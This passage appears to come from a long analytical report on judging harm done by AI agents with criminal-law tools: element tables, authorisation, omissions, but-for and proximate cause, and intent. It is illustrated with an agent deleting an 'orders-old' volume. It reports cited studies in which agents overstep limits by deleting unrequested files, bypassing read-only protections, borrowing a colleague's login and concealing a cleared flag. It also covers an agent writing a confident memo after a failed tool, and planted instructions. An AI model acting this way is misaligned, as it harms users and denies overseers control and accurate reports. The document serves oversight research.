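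The solver never receives the agent's reasoning, which helps when the agent is persuasive. In one run, an agent failed to open a briefing on media ethics and then wrote a confident policy memo about the dilemmas the briefing supposedly described. The plain judge labelled the agent honest, but FormalJudge labelled it deceptive because the tool had failed, the memo was substantial and the agent had disclosed no problem. A misleading explanation could still influence the extracting model, because a few of the questions require it to read the agent's intermediate steps.

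Ignoring the reasoning also removes most of the evidence about mental states. In the deletion case, the words "probably unused" appear only in the agent's reasoning, and without them an overseer cannot distinguish a reckless deletion from a deliberate one. The overseer could leave the reasoning out when checking the outward elements, then give it to a separate judge to assess mental states.

### The trajectory and the world the agent leaves behind

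Some facts can't be grounded in the trajectory because the trajectory doesn't contain them. For example, an agent might email a file to an internal mailing list without looking up who is on it. The trajectory would show an ordinary message to colleagues, and only the mail server's settings would show that one of the addresses belonged to an outsider.

In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave model judges the same definition of harm and varied only what each judge could see. One judge read the trajectory, including the agent's final message. Another could inspect the environment state with read-only tools but never saw the trajectory. A third had both the trajectory and the tools.

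The evaluation used three sets of runs. Two came from DecodingTrust-Arena, where testers give agents harmful instructions, such as copying private files or tampering with saved payment cards. A separate check confirmed which harms had happened. The third set was OS-Harm, a collection of 150 recorded runs of a computer-using agent, each labelled safe or unsafe by people. Because those runs were over, the state judge inspected recorded screens and files instead of a live machine. The table gives recall, the share of real harms that each arrangement caught.

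| Runs | Real harms | Trajectory judge | State judge | Either of those two | One judge with both kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust, file system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| DecodingTrust, browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

Across the two DecodingTrust sets, the trajectory judge alone had a recall of 53%. Counting a harm when either the trajectory judge or the separate state judge reported it gave a recall of 94%, since the two judges missed different harms. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, which looked like an ordinary write in the trajectory. In OS-Harm, the state judge had difficulty when the harm consisted of obeying a malicious instruction that left the machine unchanged.

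Using both judges also produced more false alarms. Among 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trajectory judge wrongly reported harm in 6, the state judge in 14, and at least one of them in 15. Setia and colleagues suspect that their state judge sometimes mistook an untidy machine for a damaged one. OS-Harm is the best guide to false alarms here because only one of the 45 file-system runs was harmless.

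A single judge given all the evidence did worse than two separate judges on every set, though the difference was tiny on the DecodingTrust sets and larger on OS-Harm. The abstract's claim that this combined judge missed more harms than the state judge is true only of the browser runs. There is stronger evidence that the judge did much less checking of its own when it also had the trajectory. On the same 150 OS-Harm runs, the combined judge made an average of 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the state judge.

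An overseer with an element table can use this finding more precisely by checking conduct against the trajectory and the result against the environment state, instead of asking both judges about "harm". Flagging a run when either judge finds harm is a sensible way to find runs that deserve attention, but it is too loose for proving an offence. A trajectory judge might find that the agent tried to make a transfer, and a state judge might find that the account is empty. Even then, the money could have left the account for another reason.

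Rows about results should also describe the loss, not one way of causing it. DecodingTrust-Arena has a fixed check for each task, which might look for a stolen file in a particular folder, and these checks caught only 8 of the 44 file-system harms. Setia and colleagues had written many of the runs to reach the same harm by another route, such as saving the file under a different name, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary runs. But agents also find routes that nobody planned for, and a row worded as "the file reached this folder" will miss them.

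### When the evidence is missing

FormalJudge prompts the extracting model to answer "YES or NO only", and the published examples of its safety rules return "safe" unless a violation is proved. If a log breaks off before a tool's reply and the model has to answer whether the tool reported an error, it may well answer no because the log shows no error. The run then passes, even though the missing reply might have reported one.

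A criminal court also acquits when the evidence has gaps, to protect a person from unjust punishment. An overseer usually has a different purpose. If nobody can tell whether a customer's files still exist, recording "no harm" may stop anyone from looking for them. The table should therefore allow a third answer, "undetermined", with a note of what evidence would settle the question.

In Setia and colleagues' study, a judge that never saw the relevant evidence gave no verdict, which they counted as an abstention, "not a no-harm". The state judge abstained on 26 of the 75 browser runs, all 26 of them harmless. It correctly judged the other 27 harmless runs, so counting the abstentions as "no harm" would have credited it with all 53 and made it look better than it was.

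Missing evidence can also produce a false finding of harm. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents do more than users ask of them. They judged about 7,500 runs with fixed rules that compared the files before and after each run and searched the agent's action logs. A person then rechecked 50 runs. Agreement between the person and the rules was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. The rules caught every violation the person found, but about a quarter of their alarms were false. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, in which a rule ran on an empty record of the files after the run. A rule of this kind needs to check that the record exists before it returns a result.

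The overseer should therefore answer "no" only with evidence, such as finding the file intact. One firm "no" rules out a harm finding, even if other rows are undetermined. If every row is either "yes" or "undetermined", the overseer has a reason to keep investigating.

When a judge abstains, someone has to investigate. An overseer can reduce that work by arranging for the right evidence before the run. A snapshot of the files taken beforehand is particularly useful for judging deletions. In one of the file-system runs, the state judge could not distinguish a deleted document from one that had never existed. It had neither the delete command recorded in the trajectory nor the list of original files that the researchers used in their independent check.

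### Circumstances that hide a judgement

Some circumstances are easy to check. An account record lists its owner, and a file system shows whether a file is read-only. Checking whether something was "authorised", "within scope" or "confidential" also requires someone to decide what those terms cover.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, provide a useful comparison. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had a language model play the part of the user and the tools from then on. That model steered three coding agents into three situations:

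- The agent's own login fails, and a named colleague's working login is in a nearby file.
- The agent needs to edit a file, but the file is read-only.
- The user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow, and never requests a change.

A model judge decided whether the agent had borrowed the login, got around the read-only protection, or edited anything when the user had only asked questions. A person then checked ten runs of each kind without seeing the judge's answers. The person and the judge agreed on all ten login runs and on all eight read-only runs that the person felt able to decide. They agreed on seven of the ten question-only runs, with a kappa of 0.44.

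The samples are very small, but all three disagreements were about what should count, not what the agent did. In each case, the agent had changed only comments or documentation. The written rule counted any edit, but the person seems to have thought these were too trivial to matter.

Even the read-only file becomes difficult if the question changes slightly. The three agents got around the protection in 87% to 94% of runs. It is easy to prove that they changed a protected file. Whether anyone had forbidden them to do so is harder, because a file can be read-only by accident, and an agent might reasonably treat the error as a fault to repair. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 of 100 runs. With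 the rule in place, a judge can compare the agent's actions with a text. (What the agent knew about its authority is a separate question about its mental state.)

Deciding what is "within scope" has the same difficulty. Qu and colleagues define an overeager action as one outside the set of authorised actions that also changes something or reads sensitive data. Log entries can prove the change, but whether the action was authorised depends on how someone drew up the set. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files, two of which are junk. Another, called ".env.old", holds the only copy of a company's production passwords and keys, and three of the four agent products tested deleted it. The deletion counts as overeager under this definition because the scenario's designers had already listed that file as off limits.

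Outside a test, nobody writes such a list for every folder. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when someone can list the boundaries before the run. Telling the agent the boundaries also changes its behaviour. In 76 scenarios run with one agent product and model, removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised the rate of overeager actions from 0% to 17.1%. It is therefore good practice for a company to tell an agent exactly what it may do, but doing so in a safety test can make the test too easy.

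"Unauthorised" can also describe two different faults. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 596 agent runs without any attacker, separates them. If a user asks an agent to compare hotels and it books one, the user never authorised that kind of action. If a user asks for a money transfer and the agent sends it without confirming the recipient and the amount, the user authorised the action but the agent skipped a check. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each mislabelled about one in six skipped checks as unauthorised actions and missed almost half of them entirely.

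It may also be unclear whose permission matters. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction to stop Perplexity's AI tool from shopping on its site for users, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the court treated the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing the site. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling does not finally decide Amazon's claims, but it shows why a permission row has to specify who was acting and who could permit the act, since a shopper may authorise a purchase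 that the shop would rather refuse.

Whoever drafts a rule about confidential data may already have decided what counts as "confidential". In one of FormalJudge's cases, a user tells an agent to send a customer list to an outside marketing agency. The agent sends it, then warns the user that the list contains names, email addresses and phone numbers. A program can check what the file contains, whether the address is external and whether the warning came first. FormalJudge returns "unsafe" because its rule forbids sharing personal data externally without a prior warning and confirmation. Whether the list was confidential *from that agency* depends on the company's contracts and on what its customers agreed to, neither of which the rule covers.

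A claim of authority in the instructions may also affect whether a judge catches harm. Setia and colleagues tested this by changing the wording of the task while keeping the agent's harmful command and its effect the same. When the instructions asked only for a confirmation at the end, the trajectory judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs. When they also described the work as an authorised procedure and told the agent to assume every instruction was authorised, it caught the harm in only 1 of 6. With so few runs, a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

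The state judge caught the harm in all 6 runs under both wordings. It never saw the instructions, so the claim of authority couldn't mislead it, but it also couldn't have recognised a genuine authorisation. For the permission row, an overseer needs to read the claim and check it against something the prompt's author doesn't control, such as an access policy or the account owner's answer.

To decide whether an action was authorised, the overseer can look up whether the access policy allowed it, whether the instructions named the thing affected, and whether anyone confirmed the action beforehand. Deciding whether a reasonable user would have expected the agent to do this requires judgement, so at least two people should answer that question separately, and the table should record any disagreement.

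### When doing nothing counts as conduct

As in criminal law, an omission can go in a conduct row only if the agent had a duty to act, but most of an agent's duties will have to come from sources other than the law.

The clearest source of a duty is a written rule that applied during the run, such as a requirement to check a volume before deleting it. The task itself can also create a duty. If a company asks an agent to watch a nightly backup and report failures, the agent breaches its duty if it doesn't report one. If the agent were translating a brochure on the same server, its task would not create that duty.

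A general sense of good practice is a weaker basis for a duty. Wang and colleagues treat the unconfirmed money transfer as a violation, even though the user in their example never asks for confirmation. Most people would probably agree that a large payment needs confirmation, but they may disagree about a $3 one. An overseer who wants such a duty should write it down before the run, with a threshold if necessary.

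Many legal systems also require people to deal with a danger they have created, even by accident. A similar duty would be useful for agents. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, GPT-5.6 Terra cleared a flag that protected a file from changes, edited the file and continued for another sixty messages without restoring the flag or telling the user it had cleared it. Clearing the flag was an act, so it counts without any special duty. Leaving the file unprotected and not telling the user were omissions, which would count only if a rule required the agent to restore or report what it changed.

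To prove an omission, the overseer has to show that the agent had a duty to act, that the occasion for it arose, that the agent had the means and that it didn't act. An agent without email access can't be faulted for failing to send an email. The overseer also needs a complete log to show that something never happened. Qu and colleagues point out that a record of shell commands omits any use of the built-in tools with which many coding agents read and search files. An overseer with only that record might conclude that an agent never opened a file when it had read all of it. Whether the omission caused a loss is a separate question.

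### The deletion case, row by row

The conduct row is the easiest to check. A program can find the delete command targeting "orders-old" in the trajectory without using a model, so the answer is yes. The server's log should contain the same command, and comparing the two would reveal a faulty or altered record.

The next row records whether the volume held data that was still in use. The overseer can't tell from the trajectory, because the agent never listed the contents and was only guessing when it called them "probably unused". Inspecting the server afterwards doesn't help much, since the volume is gone. The overseer needs evidence from before the deletion, such as a log showing that the order system was still writing to the volume that morning. A definition of "in use" would also help, perhaps any reading or writing by a live program within the past week. With such a log, the answer is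 "yes". If the log and the engineers' accounts were both missing, the answer would be "undetermined", even if everyone suspected that the data was in use.

The permission row has to be divided into technical access and consent. The command worked, so the agent's account could delete volumes, but that doesn't settle whether the company had agreed to this deletion. The instruction mentioned "old files" and didn't name any volume. Nobody confirmed the deletion, because the agent never asked. The remaining question is whether a reasonable person who asked for old files to be cleared from a staging server would have expected the agent to delete an entire volume without looking inside.

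The agent probably did not have permission to delete the volume. But the volume's name ended in "old", and someone might argue that an agent told to clear a staging server may assume that nothing on it matters. If the overseers accept that argument, the deletion was authorised and the fault, if any, was a skipped check. They would then have to answer no in this row, and the harm finding would fail. The row is much easier to answer if they decided beforehand that irreversible actions need confirmation unless the task clearly implies them. Under that rule, the agent had no permission, because the task did not clearly imply deleting this volume and the trajectory contains no confirmation.

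The skipped check still has no row of its own. If a rule had required the check, the overseer could have proved the omission by showing that no tool call listed the volume's contents before the delete command.

The result row covers both lost data and lost money. To establish that the orders are gone, someone has to try to recover the volume and search for other copies, including outside the server in places such as the payment company's records. If the search leaves out those records, this part is undetermined. Here, the volume held the only copy, so a full search finds nothing. To establish the $40,000 loss, the overseer needs invoices and time sheets, and should check that the hours on them went into rebuilding the orders and not into other repairs the company made at the same time. If half the hours went into other repairs, the loss would be smaller, but the answer would still be yes.

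The last row links the deletion to the loss. The overseer can't confirm this link directly from the trajectory or the server, because doing so requires working out what would have happened to the orders if the agent had left the volume alone.

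## Deciding whether the agent's act caused the loss

Criminal law uses two tests to decide whether conduct caused a result. The prosecution must show that the conduct was a but-for cause, meaning that the result would not have happened without it. The prosecution must also show that the conduct was a proximate cause, which requires a close enough connection to hold the defendant responsible for the result.

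### But-for cause

Under section 2.03 of the *Model Penal Code*, conduct causes a result only if it is something "but for which the result in question would not have occurred". The deletion passes this test because the volume would still have held the orders if the agent had sent no delete command.

The loss also depended on the missing backup, but the deletion is still a but-for cause. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) gives the example of poisoning a man weakened by several diseases. The poison is a but-for cause of his death as long as he would have lived without it, even if the diseases played a part.

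Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user who died after a binge on several drugs. Two medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. One said only that his death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received the 20-year minimum sentence that applies when death "results from" a drug. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision because "results from" ordinarily requires a but-for cause. The Court reasoned that people would say a first-inning home run won a baseball game that ended 1–0, but not one that ended 5–2.

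"Lead to property loss" has the same two readings, and a model judge may well output yes whenever an agent's act contributed to the loss. An overseer who wants to test for but-for causation should therefore write the row as "the loss would not have happened if the agent had not sent the delete command".

That wording also determines what we compare the real events with. Suppose the row were instead about what would have happened if the agent had asked permission. An employee who also thought the volume was unused might have told it to go ahead. The orders would then have disappeared anyway, and the failure to ask would not be a but-for cause of the loss.

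### Proximate cause

Almost every event has many but-for causes, so the law needs a way to exclude the distant ones. Robinson (2015) uses a classic example in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*. A gunman shoots at a man and misses. The man runs away, and twenty blocks later a falling piano kills him. He would not have been there without the shot, but lawyers agree that the gunman is guilty only of attempted murder. In the Model Penal Code's words, the death is "too remote or accidental in its occurrence" to have a just bearing on the gunman's liability.

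An agent's deletion could have equally remote effects. If an engineer hears about the lost orders, drives to the office at night and crashes the car, the deletion is a but-for cause of the damage to the car, but few people would hold the agent responsible for it. The lost orders are different, because a delete command normally destroys data. The missing backup was bad luck, but the chance that no other copy exists is one of the main reasons to check a volume before deleting it.

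Robinson likes the Code's standard but thinks the drafters were wrong to put it in the rules on the defendant's mental state, as if the prosecution had to prove that he intended or foresaw how the result came about. If a gunman aims at a man's heart but hits a lung, and the man drowns in his own blood, the jury has to ask whether this is the "same kind of injury or harm" as the one the gunman planned. The answer should not matter, since the gunman wanted to kill the man and did.

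Strict liability raises a more practical problem. If an offence requires no mental state towards the result, a remoteness rule that is part of the mental state requirement doesn't apply either. The Code's drafters therefore added a special provision for such offences, requiring the result to be a "probable consequence" of the conduct. Robinson would instead put the remoteness rule beside the but-for test, so that both apply to every offence that requires a result. He reports that forty-three American jurisdictions have rejected the Code's approach to causation.

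The same mistake is easy to make with an element table. If remoteness were in the mental-state column, a company that deleted that column would have no rule left for excluding the engineer's car. The table for the deletion case avoids this because its causation row has no mental state of its own, and the overseer can answer both the but-for and remoteness questions in that row.

### When the but-for test gives the wrong answer

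The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the result. Suppose two agents send commands to delete "orders-old" at the same moment, and either command alone would have destroyed it. The orders would have been lost even if one of the agents had not sent its command, so under the test neither agent caused the loss.

*Burrage* did not decide how to treat this situation. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Advisory Group Memorandum #35* (2020) explains a draft code for the District of Columbia that adds a special rule for it. When several people contribute to a result, each is a factual cause if that person's conduct alone would have been enough. This rule covers the two delete commands, but not every case with several contributors. Suppose a website runs on three servers and fails when any two of them stop, and three agents each shut one down. No single shutdown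 was necessary or sufficient for the failure, so no agent is a factual cause under either rule.

Pre-emption is a different problem, in which one cause acts before another can. Suppose a scheduled job was due to wipe the server at midnight, and the agent deleted the volume that afternoon. The orders would have been gone by the next morning whatever the agent did. The agent still destroyed them, because they were already gone when the scheduled job ran.

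Under the but-for test, too many people count as causes when the conduct is an omission. A parent who lets a child starve is a but-for cause of the death, but the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission points out that so is everyone nearby who could have fed the child. Likewise, in the deletion case, any employee with access to the server could have prevented the loss by copying the orders.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more general definition of an actual cause in 2005, and Halpern revised it in 2015. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply the revised version to groups of AI agents. It starts from a model of the relevant events and how each depends on the others. In the deletion case, the model says that the company loses the orders if someone deletes the volume and there is no backup. One or more events are then a cause of the loss if they meet three conditions:

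- The events and the loss all happened.
- Changing the events would have prevented the loss, if necessary while holding some other facts as they really were.
- No smaller group of those events meets the second condition.

Preventing the loss would have required changing both of the simultaneous commands, so the pair is the cause and each command is part of it. The same applies to the three shutdowns, since reversing any two of them would have kept the website running.

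For the scheduled wipe, we apply the definition by holding fixed the fact that the job never destroyed the orders. Without the agent's command, the orders would then have survived, so the command is a cause. The scheduled job is not a cause, because cancelling it would have changed nothing.

The definition treats an omission as an event that could have gone the other way. This makes omissions possible to analyse but doesn't reduce their number, since each employee's failure to copy the orders could still count as a cause. Someone has to decide which omissions belong in the model, and Du and Chen include only those that breach a duty written down beforehand.

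Hana Chockler and Halpern built on the original definition to measure how much an outcome depended on one event. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where *k* is the smallest number of other events that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event alone. If *k* is zero, the event is a but-for cause and has degree 1. An event that is not part of any cause has degree 0.

| Version of the deletion case | Degree for each delete command | Degree for the missing backup |
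|---|---|---|
| One agent deletes the volume | 1, since the loss already depends on the command (*k* = 0) | 1 |
| Two agents each send a sufficient command | 1/2 each, since the other command would have to go first (*k* = 1) | 1 |
| One agent deletes the volume before a scheduled wipe | 1/2, since the wipe would have to go first (*k* = 1) | 1 |

In the original case, the degrees add up to 2. Du and Chen warn that degrees are not shares of responsibility, so a company can't use them to divide the $40,000 between the agent's developer and the engineer who switched off the backup. A low degree also doesn't show that an agent behaved well. If a hundred agents had sent the same command at once, each would have a degree of 1/100, even though each did exactly what the single agent did.

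### From a signed record to a graded verdict

Du and Chen designed Audita, released in August 2026, for groups of robots and software agents whose makers, operators and insurers all have reasons to blame one another. The system works in five steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key. A message lists the earlier messages that the agent is acting on and the effect it is supposed to have. The system seals the messages into a log in which later changes are detectable.
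2. Someone defines the harmful outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. A "production gate" then discards every command whose effect never reached that outcome.
3. The system finds the causes among the remaining commands and omissions, and gives each agent a degree of responsibility.
4. It removes each proposed cause and reruns the events. If the risk of harm doesn't fall by a set amount, it does not report the cause.
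5. The verdict for each agent covers four matters taken from the civil law of negligence. They are whether the agent had a duty, whether it breached the duty, whether the breach caused the outcome, and how serious the harm was.

The gate gives a different answer from the table for the scheduled wipe. It discards the wipe before grading because the wipe destroyed nothing, so the agent's command has a degree of 1 instead of 1/2. That fits the usual intuition better, but the number no longer reflects that the orders were about to disappear anyway.

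When part of the record is missing, Audita reports a range. Suppose two commands were each sufficient to cause the loss, and someone has deleted one of them from the log. The remaining command may have been one of two causes or the only one, so its degree is between 1/2 and 1. This range is more informative than marking the whole row "undetermined".

Separating breach from causation also lets an overseer find that an agent broke a rule but that the breach made no difference. Audita's four parts do not include mental state, so an overseer could use it to judge causation but would still have to judge recklessness separately.

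In one test, Du and Chen introduced faults into a group of agents solving school mathematics problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. They measured the total gap between the responsibility that each method reported and the true figures. Audita's error was 0.159 when it had no access to the correct answers, compared with 0.589 for a model judge. The strongest alternative, which divides credit by each agent's average contribution, had an error of 0.223. Without its rules on duty, Audita's error rose to 0.408.

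In *CulpaBench*, a set of simulated accidents based on reports of real ones, Audita's error was zero on all five main types, while the model judges' average errors ranged from 0.303 to 0.343. These comparisons favour Audita because the true figures use the same measure of responsibility that it calculates. A judge that can name only one culprit will always be wrong when the right answer is 1/2 each. The model judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, and newer models might do better.

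The results on blameless accidents are more worrying for an overseer who relies on model judges. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer, while Audita never named one. In another set of accidents, a robot injured a worker because a supervisor never sent a required stop command. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the supervisor.

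The most demanding of the three assumptions behind Audita's guarantees is that every part of the system can be rerun exactly. The operators must keep the model weights and any random choices the same, and run replays one at a time, because processing several together can slightly change a model's calculations. Companies that use a commercial model over the internet usually can't control these things, so Audita can give them only statistical evidence.

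The next assumption is that agents influence one another only through the recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita still blamed nobody wrongly. The deletion case would probably break this assumption. The engineer switched off the backup two weeks before the run, perhaps from a settings page that no agent ever used. Audita would correctly find that the deletion was a cause, but might not mention the engineer at all. (The last assumption is that nobody steals a signing key.)

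Searching for causes also gets slower as more commands might have interacted. The search took about a second with 8 such commands and about a minute with 14. Each further command roughly doubles the time.

### Finding the cause from a log alone

Most overseers have an ordinary log and cannot rerun the events, so they ask a model to read the log and find the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs of agent teams that failed at a task, and human experts marked the agent and the step responsible. The best methods in 2025 identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

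Later methods do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step, selects up to four suspect steps, and uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. This resembles the but-for test, except that the model only predicts the result of the correction and the corrected task is never run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do about as well with a simple prompt. The table shows how often each approach found the right step.

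| Approach | Shorter, automatically generated logs | Longer, hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Liao and colleagues' method, with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a simple prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a simple prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 with a simple prompt | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The comparison is rough because the percentages for the simple prompts are consistent with test sets of only about 63 shorter and 28 longer logs. If so, one log would change the score on the longer set by more than three points. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the longer logs, so models are much better at identifying which agent went wrong than when it went wrong.

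Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. One 7-billion-parameter model found the right step in 14.3% of the shorter logs when given the best prompt, while a classifier found it in 47.6%. They conclude that the models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not, so part of the gap may come from the classifiers having learned what labelled errors usually look like.

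Even a perfect score on Who&When would not settle causation in the legal sense. Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In a full history of the deletion case, that would be the engineer's change to the backup and not the deletion two weeks later, although both were but-for causes. Du and Chen note that in 58.7% of the benchmark's logs, a verifier or coordinator was silent when the decisive error happened and is not labeled as responsible.

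*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark for an earlier part of the causal chain, why the agent acted as it did. It covers 1,351 trajectories, 532 of which end in an unsafe action. Each label identifies the part of the trajectory mainly responsible for the agent's final action, such as a user's instruction or a tool's output. A model drafted the labels and people reviewed them.

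One simple method reveals the trajectory piece by piece and measures how much each piece raises the probability of the action. In tests, it ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of trajectories. Another simple method, which removes one piece at a time and measures how much the probability falls, ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7%.

For unsafe actions, removing pieces found the cause 85.2% of the time when it came immediately before the action, but only 36.8% of the time when other steps came between them. The method also has the same weakness as the but-for test. If a user gives the same bad instruction twice, removing one copy may barely change the probability, so both copies will look unimportant.

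### Replaying a model that acts at random

In the deletion case, chance plays no part between the command and the loss, because a server that receives a valid delete command will delete the volume. Whether the act caused the loss is less clear when the loss depends on what a model does next, because the same model can act differently each time it reads the same text.

Suppose one agent wrote "orders-old is unused" in a shared file, and a cleaning agent read the note and deleted the orders-old volume. To find out whether the note caused the deletion, an overseer can rerun the cleaning agent from just before it read the file, with and without the note, a technique called resampling. The agent deletes the volume in 120 of 200 reruns with the note (60%) and in 30 of 200 reruns without it (15%).

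The note therefore raised the probability of a deletion by 45 percentage points. The overseer, however, wants to know whether the cleaning agent would have deleted the volume *on this occasion* without the note. Out of every 100 runs with the note, 60 end in a deletion. The agent would have deleted the volume anyway in at most 15 of those 60, so at least 45 of the deletions depended on the note. If these rates are accurate, the probability that the note was a but-for cause is at least 75%, but further reruns of this kind cannot establish whether it was.

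Whether 75% is enough depends on the standard of proof. It would meet the civil standard of "more likely than not", but it clearly leaves room for reasonable doubt in a criminal case. Banka's death raised the same problem because an expert could say that he would have been much less likely to die without the heroin, but not that he would have lived. The overseer should choose a threshold before running the test and record both rates in the causation row.

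The rates are also only estimates. For models that can't be rerun exactly, Du and Chen subtract a margin for chance before reporting a cause. With 200 reruns of each kind and 95% confidence, the margin is about 21 points, so a measured rise of 45 points in the risk would confirm that the note raised it by at least 24. Their own experiments avoided this problem by making each model always choose its most likely next word. That gives a definite answer for a model run that way, but companies often let their agents choose less likely words too.

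### When somebody else also made a choice

Replays help even less in deciding whether a cause is proximate. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission calls this a "normative evaluation", meaning a judgement about what would be fair. Under its draft, the test is whether the result was reasonably foreseeable in the way it happened. If the result depended on another person's deliberate choice, the test also includes whether it is just to hold the defendant responsible.

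Some states have a similar rule. New Jersey's statute (Justia, *Causal relationship between conduct and result*) adds to the Code's wording that the result must not be too "dependent on another's volitional act". The Hawaii State Legislature's commentary on its own version credits a suggestion by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

Another person's choice can break the causal connection between an act and a harm even when that choice was foreseeable. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission imagines a basketball player who scores the winning basket although he knows that a violent opponent will almost certainly beat someone up over the defeat. The basket is a but-for cause of the injuries, and the beating was foreseeable, but punishing the player for the injuries would be hard to justify.

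With AI agents, the person who makes the choice is often the one who approves a step. Suppose the agent had asked a manager whether to delete the volume "orders-old", and the manager had approved. The request and the approval would both be but-for causes. If the agent had said it hadn't looked inside the volume, the manager's decision would have been informed, and it seems fair to attribute the loss to him. If it had told him the volume was empty, his approval would have rested on a false statement and should count for much less. His approval should perhaps also count for less if he had three hundred requests to approve that day and no time to read them.

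An overseer could rerun the events with the manager refusing the deletion. The rerun would show that the orders survive, but not how much the manager should have checked before approving it. The approval also affects whether the agent acted without permission. If the manager had the authority to allow the deletion and understood what he was allowing, that element is not met, and the overseer need not decide whether the agent was a proximate cause.

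With a planted instruction, another person acts before the agent does. Suppose an outsider hides a sentence in a file on the server telling any agent that reads it to delete "orders-old", and the agent obeys. In cases like this, Chen and colleagues usually label the planted text as the primary cause and the unsafe action as the behaviour to explain. That is sensible for a security team trying to find out how the attacker got in, but the deletion is still a but-for cause of the loss.

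When an outsider plants an instruction and an agent follows it, the agent's act comes between the outsider's act and the loss. The law on "volitional" acts was written for people, and it is unclear whether an agent's decision to obey should count as a free choice that weakens the outsider's connection to the loss. Treating the agent as a tool avoids the problem, since a burglar is no less responsible for a broken door because he used a crowbar. But unlike a crowbar, an agent can ignore an instruction, and many agents do ignore planted ones.

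An attacker can choose which agent will look guilty. Du and Chen simulated an insider who sends a harmful command only if a particular well-behaved agent has already sent an ordinary message. The harm would not have happened without that message, so the innocent agent was a but-for cause, with a degree of 1, in all 600 simulated incidents. Audita never found it culpable, because it had breached no duty. Findings of culpability depend on which duties someone has written down. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the causal facts the same, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases.

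When an outsider plants an instruction for the agent, the overseer should fill in one table for the outsider and another for the agent. The but-for part of the causation row can be "yes" in both. People tend to see a stronger causal link to someone they already blame, so it is safer to answer the but-for part before discussing who was at fault. The remoteness part then needs a written reason, for example that the agent had clear instructions to ignore commands it found in files, or that nobody had told it which text to trust.

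## Testing whether the agent aimed at the harm

A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model will want to know whether the agent intended the loss its deletion caused. An agent that was trying to destroy the orders is much more worrying than one that was trying to tidy a server, even if both sent the same command. In its written reasoning, the agent mentioned only a volume that was "probably unused". But models can leave things out of their reasoning, so the developer also needs evidence from how the agent behaves.

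### Aims, means and side effects

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) uses a definition of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants it, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

In 2022, Hal Ashton also listed requirements for any legal definition of intent that applies to algorithms. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) summarises the list and uses an example to help distinguish the kinds of intent. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

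| Kind of intent | How Bob regards the result | Example | Closest mental state in the *Model Penal Code* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | It is what he is after | The insurance payment | Purpose |
| As a means | It has to happen before he can get what he is after | The damage to the garage | Purpose |
| Oblique, or indirect | It is an almost certain side effect, wanted or not | The destruction of Alice's car | Knowledge |

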